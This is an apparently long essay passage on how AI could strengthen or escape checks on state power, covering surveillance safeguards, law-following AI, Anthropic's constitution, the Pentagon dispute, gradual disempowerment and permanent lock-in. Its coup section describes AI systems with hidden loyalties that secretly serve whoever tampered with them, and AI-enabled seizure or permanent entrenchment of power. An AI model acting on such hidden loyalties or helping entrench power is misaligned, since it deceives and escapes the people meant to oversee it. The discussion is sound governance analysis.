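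*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used four AI models to score the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade, from 0 to 10. One model's latest scores for India were 8.5 for the state and 8.0 for society, well inside the corridor. Lebanon's were 1.9 and 4.8. In Iran after 1979 and China after 1949, revolutions briefly strengthened society, but the new states soon became stronger than society. The scores are only a rough illustration. The models had probably seen the expert ratings used for comparison, yet their estimates of how state power changed hardly matched those ratings.

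### Too little state and too much

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, fears that AI could push countries out of the corridor on either side. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that individual rights have historically depended on strong central governments, and that the size of a government depends partly on the cost of monitoring. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that between 1817 and 1905 the US federal bureaucracy grew as railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials.

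AI makes monitoring much cheaper still, but Hammond expects private organisations to gain more from this than liberal governments. If AI could detect lies with 99.999 per cent reliability, the police still could not force an American suspect to take the test, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from incriminating themselves. But an employer could secretly run it on a video of a job interview, and a law against compulsory lie detector tests would be almost impossible to enforce. Hammond thinks a kind of high-tech anarchy could replace governments that fall too far behind. Governments that see this coming will be tempted to impose totalitarian controls.

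Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, examine two dangers in a world with AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. Criminals could use it to create false identities and financial structures that officials could not see through. Governments could use it to punish every minor offence, including those that police now sensibly ignore. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled its self-driving software because it rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Regulators could see every rolling stop and held the software to a standard that would seem draconian for people. Bullock and his co-authors see one possible benefit in strict enforcement, which would press legislators to repair bad laws.

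Bullock and his co-authors worry most that AI in government agencies could centralize control. If AI systems do the work of whole agencies and follow instructions reliably, a few people could end up making all the decisions. They recommend technology that protects privacy but allows "authorized privacy piercing" in specific, well-defined circumstances. They don't say who would define those circumstances or how anyone would enforce the definition.

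### Mechanisms that could limit the state

Most surveillance systems collect everything and rely on rules about who may look. Structured transparency is a set of techniques that let an authority learn one fact without seeing the rest of the data. An airport sniffer dog similarly detects explosives without revealing anything else about a suitcase. In the pathogen case, software could compare encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted list of banned sequences, and the health ministry would learn only that an order had matched. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) recommends such tools as a way to get more use out of data for the same loss of privacy, but not as a complete solution. The tools cannot determine what belongs on the list, so a repressive government could search private messages for the wording of a protest leaflet and get the information it wanted by learning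 only who had written it.

A warrant requires the police to convince a judge before they learn whose order matched. Cryptography can help enforce this rule. Suppose five institutions each hold part of a key, and any three can unlock a name together. Two corrupt institutions could not identify anyone on their own, and a genuine investigation could continue even if two institutions lost their parts.

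Judges and auditors also need records they can trust. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate the codes, so outsiders need to keep copies of recent ones. They can then detect altered entries, but not searches that nobody recorded.

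A government can also divide the system among several institutions. The police might run the sensors, the courts might control the keys, and an audit office might keep the logs. But if all three used the same company's AI, one flaw or hidden instruction could affect them all. Bullock and colleagues warn that a model shared by many agencies could make harmful decisions on a scale that local oversight would struggle to match. Using several independent suppliers reduces this risk, but by less if their models were trained on similar data.

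Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want checks and balances to cover AI itself. They treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, without claiming that these systems are conscious or should count as legal persons. Treating AI this way could help lawmakers notice power that no official is exercising, but it might also make it easier for a company to blame its software.

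Some decisions may need to stay with people however good AI becomes. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call these the "non-delegable core", which covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. They think a person must take part in making each of these decisions, and that checking the results later is not enough. They argue that someone has to bear responsibility and be open to removal, and that having one AI review another never provides such a person. They do not claim that people would decide better.

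Engin and colleagues admit that this limit would be hard to maintain, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for anyone to second-guess it. In the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government gradually removed human review of the debt notices, and it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable. A government would therefore need to check that its officials were really making the decisions. Airports already check their security staff with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. A government could similarly plant false alerts and retrain or replace officials who approved them.

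### Emergency powers that expire

In an emergency, some of these checks may be too slow. The Roman dictatorship is the historical model for suspending them safely. The Senate could ask a consul to appoint a dictator for a particular task, usually a war. The dictator had authority over the other magistrates, but he was supposed to resign when the task was done, and in any case within six months. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm to become dictator in 458 BC, defeated an invading army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

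The time limit worked for about three centuries but failed once generals had armies more loyal to them than to the republic. Sulla captured Rome and became dictator with no fixed term in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. By then, nobody in Rome could make a dictator with a loyal army step down. An AI police force that obeyed one commander would create the same problem.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes making emergency powers harder to renew as time passes. A simple majority of legislators could approve them for two or three months, but extensions would need 60 per cent, then 70 per cent and finally 80 per cent. This partly answers the worry that a permanent threat makes every renewal as easy to justify as the first. But it works only if the opposition has enough seats to block an extension. El Salvador's state of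 exception lasts 30 days at a time, and since 2024 Bukele's party has held 54 of the assembly's 60 seats, or 90 per cent, which is enough to meet even Ackerman's highest threshold alone.

Engineers could also design emergency AI tools to stop working unless the legislature issued a new digital key. The powers would then lapse by default, without anyone having to persuade the police to give them up. The police could still bypass this limit if they could copy the tools or issue the key themselves.

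### One alert, from sensor to arrest

Suppose a government adopts all of these limits, and screening software then flags a vaccine researcher's DNA order as a match for a banned pathogen. The table traces the alert to a court hearing, using Bovens's three parts of accountability (transparency, answerability and sanction).

| Step | Safeguard | What it adds to accountability | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
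| Software finds a match | The ministry sees no other orders, and an outside committee checks the list of banned sequences | Transparency about the rule | Officials keep a second list that the committee never sees |
| The system records the match | A tamper-evident log, with copies at a court and an audit office | Transparency about what the system did | Someone runs a search without recording it |
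| Another company's AI checks the match | Independent suppliers | Transparency, since a disagreement points to a possible error | Both systems make the same mistake |
| Police ask for the researcher's name | A judge must approve a warrant, and three of the five key holders must unlock the name | Answerability, since the police must justify the request | The judge approves every request |
| An officer decides whether to arrest her | The decision belongs to the non-delegable core | Answerability and possible sanction, since a named person is responsible | The officer always follows the software's advice |
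| AI prepares the arrest | The system refuses to continue without a valid warrant | Nothing directly, though it may prevent an abuse | The ministry switches to a system that does not refuse |
| A different judge hears the case within two days | The researcher has a lawyer and can see the log | Answerability and sanction, since the judge can free her and order compensation | An emergency decree suspends the hearing |

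The warrant is especially important because the police do not have to justify themselves until halfway through the process, and they may face no consequences until after the researcher has lost her freedom. If she has a licence to work with a weakened strain, a careful judge could end the case at the warrant stage, but a careless one would leave her to prove from a cell that she is licensed.

The table also applies only if the police have to arrest someone. If the software cancelled the order instead, the researcher would need a separate right to challenge the cancellation.

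### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn in *Law-Following AI* (2025) against replacing officials, who sometimes refuse illegal orders, with "AI henchmen" that would obey such orders. They want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it worked for, but only within the law. The proposal builds on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents must obey the law even when they act for someone else (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

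Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI can already read and reason about ordinary laws, and future agents could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They also think lawsuits are often a weak remedy against governments, since legal immunity protects many officials, so it is better to prevent the illegal act. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any government power.

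In the pathogen case, a police officer might ask an AI agent to work out the researcher's name from delivery records before a judge has approved a warrant. A law-following agent would refuse. Cases where the law is incomplete or unclear are harder. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Anyone may read a stranger's public posts, for example, but a million agents reading everyone's posts could produce a list of a country's dissidents. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear how to apply them to AI.

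A law can also be unjust. El Salvador's legislature suspended the right to a defence, so an AI system that simply followed the law might have helped to carry out the detentions. Anthropic tries to deal with this problem in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The constitution says that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on whether the law requires them.

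The constitution gives Claude three things to consider when judging whether power is legitimate. One is whether people are gaining it through a process widely seen as fair, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits. The others are whether courts, elections and a free press can still check it, and whether its holders act openly. Claude must never help anyone trying to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, however persuasive their argument. In less extreme cases, it uses its own judgement. Bukele's government would be a difficult case, because he won his election easily and runs his campaign against the gangs in public, but little is left to check him.

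Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a limited safeguard. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models, so it may not fully apply to a model built for a special purpose. Anthropic also wants Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, so Claude may refuse to take part in something but should not use deception or sabotage to prevent it. This is sensible while nobody can be sure that an AI's values are sound, but it means Claude's refusal would not stop a government that could use another model.

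### Who writes the rules

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) accepts that publishing an AI's principles makes them easier to criticise, but objects that people still cannot see how the AI reached a particular decision, and that a private company has made political choices on their behalf. He proposes that the public in each jurisdiction write its own AI constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it to train every frontier model that operates there, including private ones. Anthropic's consultation with members of the American public was much more limited. Abiri calls his proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that training AI on a constitution works.

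Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the public should choose an AI's rules instead of experts in ethics. If someone could prove which rules were right, that might be enough to justify them. Since nobody can, a fair political process might provide the missing justification. But they think that people who rely on this argument still have to show four things:

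- An AI's rules can really coerce the people who use it.
- This coercion would be illegitimate.
- A democratic decision would make it legitimate.
- Leaving the decision to experts would not.

Another argument for public involvement is that large groups can make good decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. For example, if each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time in a group of 1,001 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 10,001. But if each has a 49 per cent chance, the majority in the larger group will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely judge independently, and would do so even less if most of them consulted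 the same chatbot. The two writers favour combining experts with public participation, along with safeguards against any one group monopolising AI.

Even a constitution drafted by the public would need rights that a majority cannot vote away, because a frightened public might well write one that let the government watch an unpopular minority.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested who may set limits on a government's AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused to accept any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work.

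The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the democratic argument for this is strong. Voters elect the president and Congress, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses of its products, private companies would in effect be making military policy. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander who relies on Claude during an operation needs to know that Anthropic will not change how the model behaves.

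Anthropic's argument depends partly on gaps in the law. In a February statement, Amodei wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He also thought existing models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic can also argue that turning down a contract does not give a company control over the army, because the army can buy from someone else.

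Courts have since ruled on two separate designations. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the other, which the government had made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two courts reached different results, but a government can have a real security concern about a company and also punish it for its speech.

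Law-following AI would not have resolved this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about uses that might be legal. The government's democratic argument is strongest if only two or three companies make good enough models, since a refusal by one of them is then close to a veto. The argument is weaker if the government can easily switch suppliers, though even then the government might reasonably refuse to buy from a company whose conditions it dislikes. Punishing the company is more worrying, because other suppliers would learn not to set conditions, and having several suppliers would then protect the public less.

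Ideally, Congress would decide what surveillance to allow. A statute would apply to every agency and supplier, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it. But Congress may take years to act, if it acts at all, and until then a supplier's conditions may be one of the few limits on surveillance that the law already allows.

### Whether the operator also controls the safeguards

The main objection to all these mechanisms is that whoever runs the system may also control its safeguards. A ruling party could appoint the judges who approve the warrants and the auditors who read the logs, and change the law that the AI follows. Bostrom's suggestion that the High-tech Panopticon might need permission from several independent bodies has the same weakness if one party controls them all.

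Acemoglu's own view makes the objection harder to answer. He told MIT News, in *The permanent struggle for liberty*, that democracy and liberty come from people organising to defend themselves and "don't originate from checks and balances or from clever institutional design". In his view, good laws are partly a result of that struggle. He and Robinson think admirers of the American Constitution pay too little attention to the popular pressure that produced the Bill of Rights and later extended people's rights. If they are right, a government could copy every safeguard in the table and still become despotic.

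One reply is that safeguards can be useful even if they can be broken. Every constitution depends on people who could ignore it. A system with divided keys and outside copies of its logs forces a would-be despot to win over more people and makes it harder to do so secretly. The opposition could appoint some of the key holders, and newspapers could keep copies of the log codes. These measures give people more warning, but the warning helps only if they can still act on it.

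A better reply is to strengthen society as well as limit the state, in keeping with the Red Queen effect. Defence lawyers, journalists and unions could use AI as capable as the government's to examine its records and challenge its decisions. Bullock and colleagues also suggest AI agents to represent individual citizens in politics. But people need to be willing to use these tools. According to Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, Acemoglu and Robinson think a state stays shackled when people habitually protest against abuses and have institutions, such as legislatures, that help them do so.

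Protesters also need some leverage over their rulers. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy to spread because it made mass protests more likely and harder to suppress. Workers could shut down industries that their rulers depended on. AI could make it much easier for citizens to discover abuses and organise against them, but it could also make strikes much less threatening.

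## Whether people could still correct or remove the authority

If AI systems ran the power stations, collected the taxes and staffed the police, people might keep every legal right to strike, protest and vote, but rulers would lose very little by ignoring them. Whether accountability lasts may therefore depend on how much rulers need the people they govern, as well as on the constitution.

### Why rulers need the people they rule

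Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that two things keep governments roughly in line with what their people want. Citizens influence them deliberately, by voting, protesting and going to court. Governments, even dictatorships, also depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people underestimate it because no state has ever existed without it.

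They expect AI to weaken governments' dependence on their citizens in several ways. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its people are healthy, educated and employed. If its police and soldiers are machines, it no longer has to worry that human forces will stand aside during a revolt because it has mistreated their families. And if AI systems draft and interpret the law, fewer citizens can understand the rules well enough to object.

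As in Ball's account of delegation, none of this requires anyone to plot it, and life might even improve. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which crime is low, public services work well and people still vote, but their votes change little. They also consider an "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

Taxing AI and paying everyone an income, the usual remedy for mass unemployment, would make this worse in one respect, because it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI early, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. The timing is sensible, but the tax would itself give governments an income that does not come from their citizens' work. If the law required the money to be paid directly to citizens,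 so that the government had to tax it back, this might preserve some of the government's dependence on them for as long as it obeyed the law.

### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already depend less on their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by payments from abroad, usually for oil, rather than by taxes on its people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that dependence on citizens keeps governments accountable, the governments of rentier states should be harder to hold to account.

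Most of the evidence suggests that oil wealth hinders democracy. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which concluded that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. He also reports that no country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Because democracy was spreading in many places over the same period, the researchers also compared each country with the general trend among oil producers. After 15 years, the countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points out of 100 relative to that trend, and by about 13 points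 for those that peaked after 1980. They remained much less democratic than countries without oil, and the researchers are cautious about calling the oil decline the cause.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2009) reached the opposite conclusion. It found that growing reliance on oil or minerals did not make a country less democratic. The study compared countries with their own past instead of with one another, which helps to rule out the possibility that a country has both oil and a dictator for some older reason.

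Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, which go back to 1800. They found that oil had no strong effect on democracy before the 1970s but a large one from about 1980. After 1980, countries that produced little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments gaining a larger share of the profits. Foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. This seems the best reading of the dispute, since oil could hardly free a government from relying on taxes while most of the profits went abroad.

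How well the comparison with AI holds therefore depends partly on who collects the profits. If AI companies keep them, governments will still need other revenue, but the companies might then become the power that nobody can remove. The oil studies are also somewhat reassuring for established democracies. Ross finds that oil mainly keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies and does much less to turn democracies into dictatorships. Norway, for example, was a secure democracy when it found oil and remains one.

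Oil revenue can replace taxes, but a regime still needs people to guard the palace and read intercepted letters. In the 36 countries with declining oil, protests grew for six or seven years after the peak, while violence by government agents did not increase. Andersen and colleagues infer that the regimes were unable or unwilling to crush the protests. Automated police might have enabled the regimes to do so.

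Oil states also show that rulers can be generous without being accountable. Governments in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on citizens, partly to keep them from demanding a say. *Token Taxes* is wrong to claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. Researchers still disagree about exactly how oil protects autocrats, but such spending is a leading explanation, and a government made rich by AI could afford much more of it.

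### How the vote spread

Kulveit and colleagues also draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive partly because they needed taxes and soldiers for their wars. Some extensions of the vote fit this argument. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in February 1918, while it was still fighting the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners pointed out that 18-year-olds were fighting in Vietnam.

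Other cases fit badly. Prussia conscripted its men for a century, but elections to its parliament gave the rich far more weight than the poor until 1918. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was not at war and had no plans to send women to fight.

Scholars also disagree about why countries extended the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites shared the vote to prevent revolution. The poor had no reason to trust a promise of future reform, but with the vote they could protect their own interests. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that elites could gain from a wider vote even if nobody threatened them, because politicians would then compete by offering public services instead of favours to a few. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) finds that unrest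 helps to explain why poorer men got the vote, while women got it more because parties were looking for supporters.

So the need for soldiers and taxes was one cause among several. If the main cause was fear of revolution, AI could remove that fear as well. If it was competition between parties, the prospects are better, because parties will want supporters for as long as votes decide who governs. But votes decide this only if soldiers, police and officials stop obeying a government that has lost. If an automated army kept taking orders from a defeated president, the president could stay in power despite the vote.

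### Coups, and power that concentrates without one

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines that danger. Its authors, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identify three things that would make it easier for a small group, or even one person, to seize a state:

- Loyalty to one leader: AI systems could replace soldiers and officials and obey a single person, who would no longer need to win over human supporters.
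- Hidden loyalty: an AI system could appear to serve the public while secretly serving whoever had tampered with it.
- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves, and use it to outplan everyone else.

All three depend on AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025, though AI has advanced quickly since. Davidson and his co-authors think such coups could happen even in established democracies. They recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that independent auditors check it for hidden loyalties, and that no single person direct enough military AI to take over. AI that refuses unlawful orders would also help. But they admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections first.

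Hadshar has since stressed that power could concentrate without a coup. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for a podcast in December 2025, doubted that people would give up hard-won political rights. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but she imagined party insiders using biased AI to choose candidates who suited the big technology companies. Almost nobody would have a job, so voters would choose whoever offered the best handouts. A small group would decide foreign policy, investment and what the public heard about both, and voters might not mind because they would be getting richer.

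Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people lose the ability to govern if they stop practising. The evidence is a simulation, which mostly shows what follows from its own assumptions, but the claim is plausible.

A gradual loss of this kind is harder to resist than a coup because nobody can say when it happened. After a coup, soldiers, judges and foreign governments would have to decide whether to recognise the new rulers. In Hadshar's story, the same government wins the same kind of election as before, so they would face no such decision.

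Safeguards against one group can strengthen another. Hadshar told Qureshi that auditing AI for hidden loyalties might stop a company from seizing power, but would also stop it from secretly adding a way to switch the system off if a government abused it. Government oversight of AI companies has a similar drawback. She doesn't think this makes the safeguards useless, but it is a reason to ask who would gain power from each one.

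### AI in the hands of courts, legislatures and citizens

The same technology could make rulers much easier to watch. Suppose a ministry makes a million decisions a year about permits and benefits, and 100 of them unlawfully punish critics of the government. A parliamentary committee has enough staff to read 1,000 files. If it picks them at random, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one of the 100.

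If the committee had an AI system that read all million files, recognised 90 per cent of the unlawful decisions and wrongly flagged one lawful decision in a thousand, the system would flag 90 unlawful decisions and about 1,000 lawful ones. The staff would have slightly more to read than before, but they would find 90 unlawful decisions where they would probably have found none. These numbers are invented, but AI already reads huge numbers of documents well, and legislatures have always been short of people to do it.

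Hadshar favours giving several branches of government the best AI systems, so that courts and legislatures don't have to check an executive that can think much faster than they can. She also has hopes for tools that help people make sense of events and act together. Large groups have usually struggled to organise because each member has little time and little to gain. If AI did most of the organising, she told Qureshi, the majority might become more powerful than it has ever been.

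This is a serious answer to the argument from dependence, which is mainly about what citizens would lose. A government that needed its people less might still face people who were far better informed and organised. But the committee needs access to the ministry's files and an AI that the ministry has not tampered with. If the legislature and the executive relied on the same system, the checks could fail together, as Rost warns. Citizens' tools would also help anyone organising a coup.

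Once the committee has found its 90 cases, the harder problem is acting on them. In Bovens's terms, AI improves transparency and helps people demand answers, but somebody must still be able to impose consequences. If the minister refuses to resign, the court can issue an order, but the police may not enforce it. AI helps citizens most while the people or machines that enforce the law still answer to someone other than the government. A society that wants to keep its rulers accountable would therefore do well to automate auditing long before it automates its army.

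### How an order could become permanent

People have outlived bad governments such as the Soviet Union, which lasted 69 years, and Nazi Germany, which lasted twelve. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could make some institutions last for millions of years.

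An institution would first need to preserve its values exactly. A written constitution does this poorly because nobody can ask its drafters about cases they did not foresee. With AGI, the founders could train an artificial mind on their views, discuss thousands of difficult cases with it, and store it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Constitution needed interpreting, and treating their answer as final.

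Comparing copies can also correct errors in digital storage. If each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error at a given point, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies all over the world.

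Even with perfect storage, an AI's goals might change as it kept learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this. For an important decision, the institution could run a fresh copy of the original AI and give it only the information it needed. It could also brief several copies differently and check whether they agreed. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and the institution could regularly reset both. If an argument kept changing its AI systems' views, the institution could keep them away from it. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

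Finally, the institution would have to defeat its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has unchallenged military and economic power. It could then run more loyal AI systems than there are people, and use them to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power. It could even assign an AI to watch each person full time. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. That is more than 600 times the $140 per person that Bostrom used to illustrate the cost of his Panopticon. If prices fell at the historical rates that Finnveden and colleagues cite, they would reach that level in 11 to 36 years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

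They then consider why governments have fallen in the past, and whether the same things could still bring one down.

| Source of change | Past example | Why it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Death of rulers | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
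| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A power far enough ahead could prevent any invention from helping its rivals |
| Revolt | Armies joined coups or let them succeed | Automated forces would not change sides |

The death of rulers may matter less as a check on power than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Most dictators lose power in some other way first. Losing revolt and foreign intervention as checks would therefore matter more, and both would disappear only if one authority became overwhelmingly strong. Hadshar sees another possibility, in which a few rival powers use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to leave one another alone.

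Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution lasting millions of years is feasible, but they don't predict that anyone will build one, and they accept that almost nobody may want one they could not later change. They are confident about storing values and surviving disasters, but less sure that engineers could align AGI (make it reliably pursue the intended goals) and keep it aligned. They think this is likely to be solvable with enough time and effort. If it is not, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, which would not restore democratic control. MacAskill is not very confident that such permanent changes will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

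The weakest part of the argument is its assumption of dominance. An institution that has already defeated all its rivals can probably stay in power, but the argument does not show how likely any institution is to reach that position. But an authority could end self-government in far less than a million years, because after eighty years hardly anyone would remember living under anything else.

An authority could become permanent without anyone deciding at the start that it should. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. AGI might make wars and shifts of power happen much faster, so even leaders who only wanted to live out their lives in peace would have a reason to take the first step.

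### Clauses that nobody may amend

Permanence is not always bad, since the same AI that could entrench a bad regime could also protect basic human rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect some of these rights forever, and that some stability may be needed to prevent a worse regime from making itself permanent.

Some constitutions already prohibit majorities from abolishing democracy. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself. The vote reached the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was written to prevent any majority from doing this again. Two-thirds of each house can amend most of it, but Article 79(3) prohibits any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity,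 democracy and the division of the country into federal states.

Other constitutions have protected less admirable things. Article V of the US Constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Its drafters were also trying to stop later majorities from changing something they valued.

Unamendable clauses have so far depended on people to apply them. A 1968 amendment to Germany's Basic Law allowed the state to intercept private communications without ever telling the people affected, and to replace their right to go to court with review by a body that parliament appointed. In 1970, the Constitutional Court ruled by five votes to three that this did not violate Article 79(3), the Basic Law's unamendable clause. El Salvador's constitution protected alternation in the presidency from amendment, but in 2021 judges whom President Bukele's party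 had appointed four months earlier ruled that he could run again.

An AI guardian of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe could have stopped Bukele. Its loyalty would not depend on who appointed the judges, and if it controlled the police, it would not need the judges. But in the German case, it would have had to choose between two views that able judges had held in good faith, and nobody could have revisited its choice. The Basic Law gives Germans two options that such a guardian might block. Article 146 allows them to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution that they freely adopt. Article 20 gives them the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order if no other remedy is available, but that right is of little use to people who are too weak to resist.

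### Fixing a procedure without fixing its results

One solution is to make only the method of change permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all but a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. They add that an authority able to prevent every revolution could still let people change the system by voting. The AI would permanently guarantee fair elections without favoring any outcome.

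*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test of whether people remain in control. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. By that definition, a permanent ban on nuclear weapons removes people's control over one question, while a permanent guarantee of elections may leave them in control of nearly everything, provided the government carries out what they vote for.

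But choosing a voting procedure already involves decisions about outcomes. If British reformers had entrusted their electoral system to an incorruptible AI in 1832, it would have guaranteed regular elections in which no woman and few working men could vote. Future disputes might concern whether AI systems should vote, or whether a person who makes a thousand digital copies of himself gets a thousand votes. An AI guarding elections would also have to decide what counts as a free election, and its decision would influence who wins. For example, it might have to decide whether a party is campaigning or coercing voters when it persuades them through AI companions they have known since childhood.

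Letting voters change the procedure too would solve this, but then they could abolish elections, or a government could persuade them to. One compromise would let voters change who votes, how, and for what, but block any decision that would prevent the next generation from reversing it. Delay would also help. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can vote out the amendment's supporters before it becomes law.

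This would lock in far less than a permanent set of policies would, and it seems the most defensible use of AI for this purpose. It still could not be neutral, because the guardian would have to decide which irreversible acts to forbid. Some acts, such as letting a species die out or releasing an AI system that nobody can recall, are irreversible whatever the law says, but a rule against every irreversible act would block much of ordinary life. The procedure would also protect people's votes but not their judgement, so an authority that could shape what people wanted might produce the consent it needed.

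So fixing the method of change leaves most results open but settles some of them. If people can overrule the guardian when it interprets the method badly, a determined faction might also overrule it for bad reasons. If they cannot, the guardian is the final authority on what democracy means. Existing democracies accept the first risk and have occasionally collapsed because of it, but their successors were able to try again.

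### AI that belongs to no one

The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks achieving the usual aim of AI safety research would endanger democracy. Researchers often call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. Friederich points out that a highly capable AI of this kind would give its operators enormous power, whatever their goals. They might use it well for years, but operators get replaced, and holding power changes people. He thinks catastrophic misuse would be almost certain in time.

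He distinguishes this danger from obedient AI, which would last as long as the AI did, from the better-known risk that AI will pursue goals nobody intended. That risk would be greatest during the transition to AGI and would largely pass once engineers knew how to prevent it.

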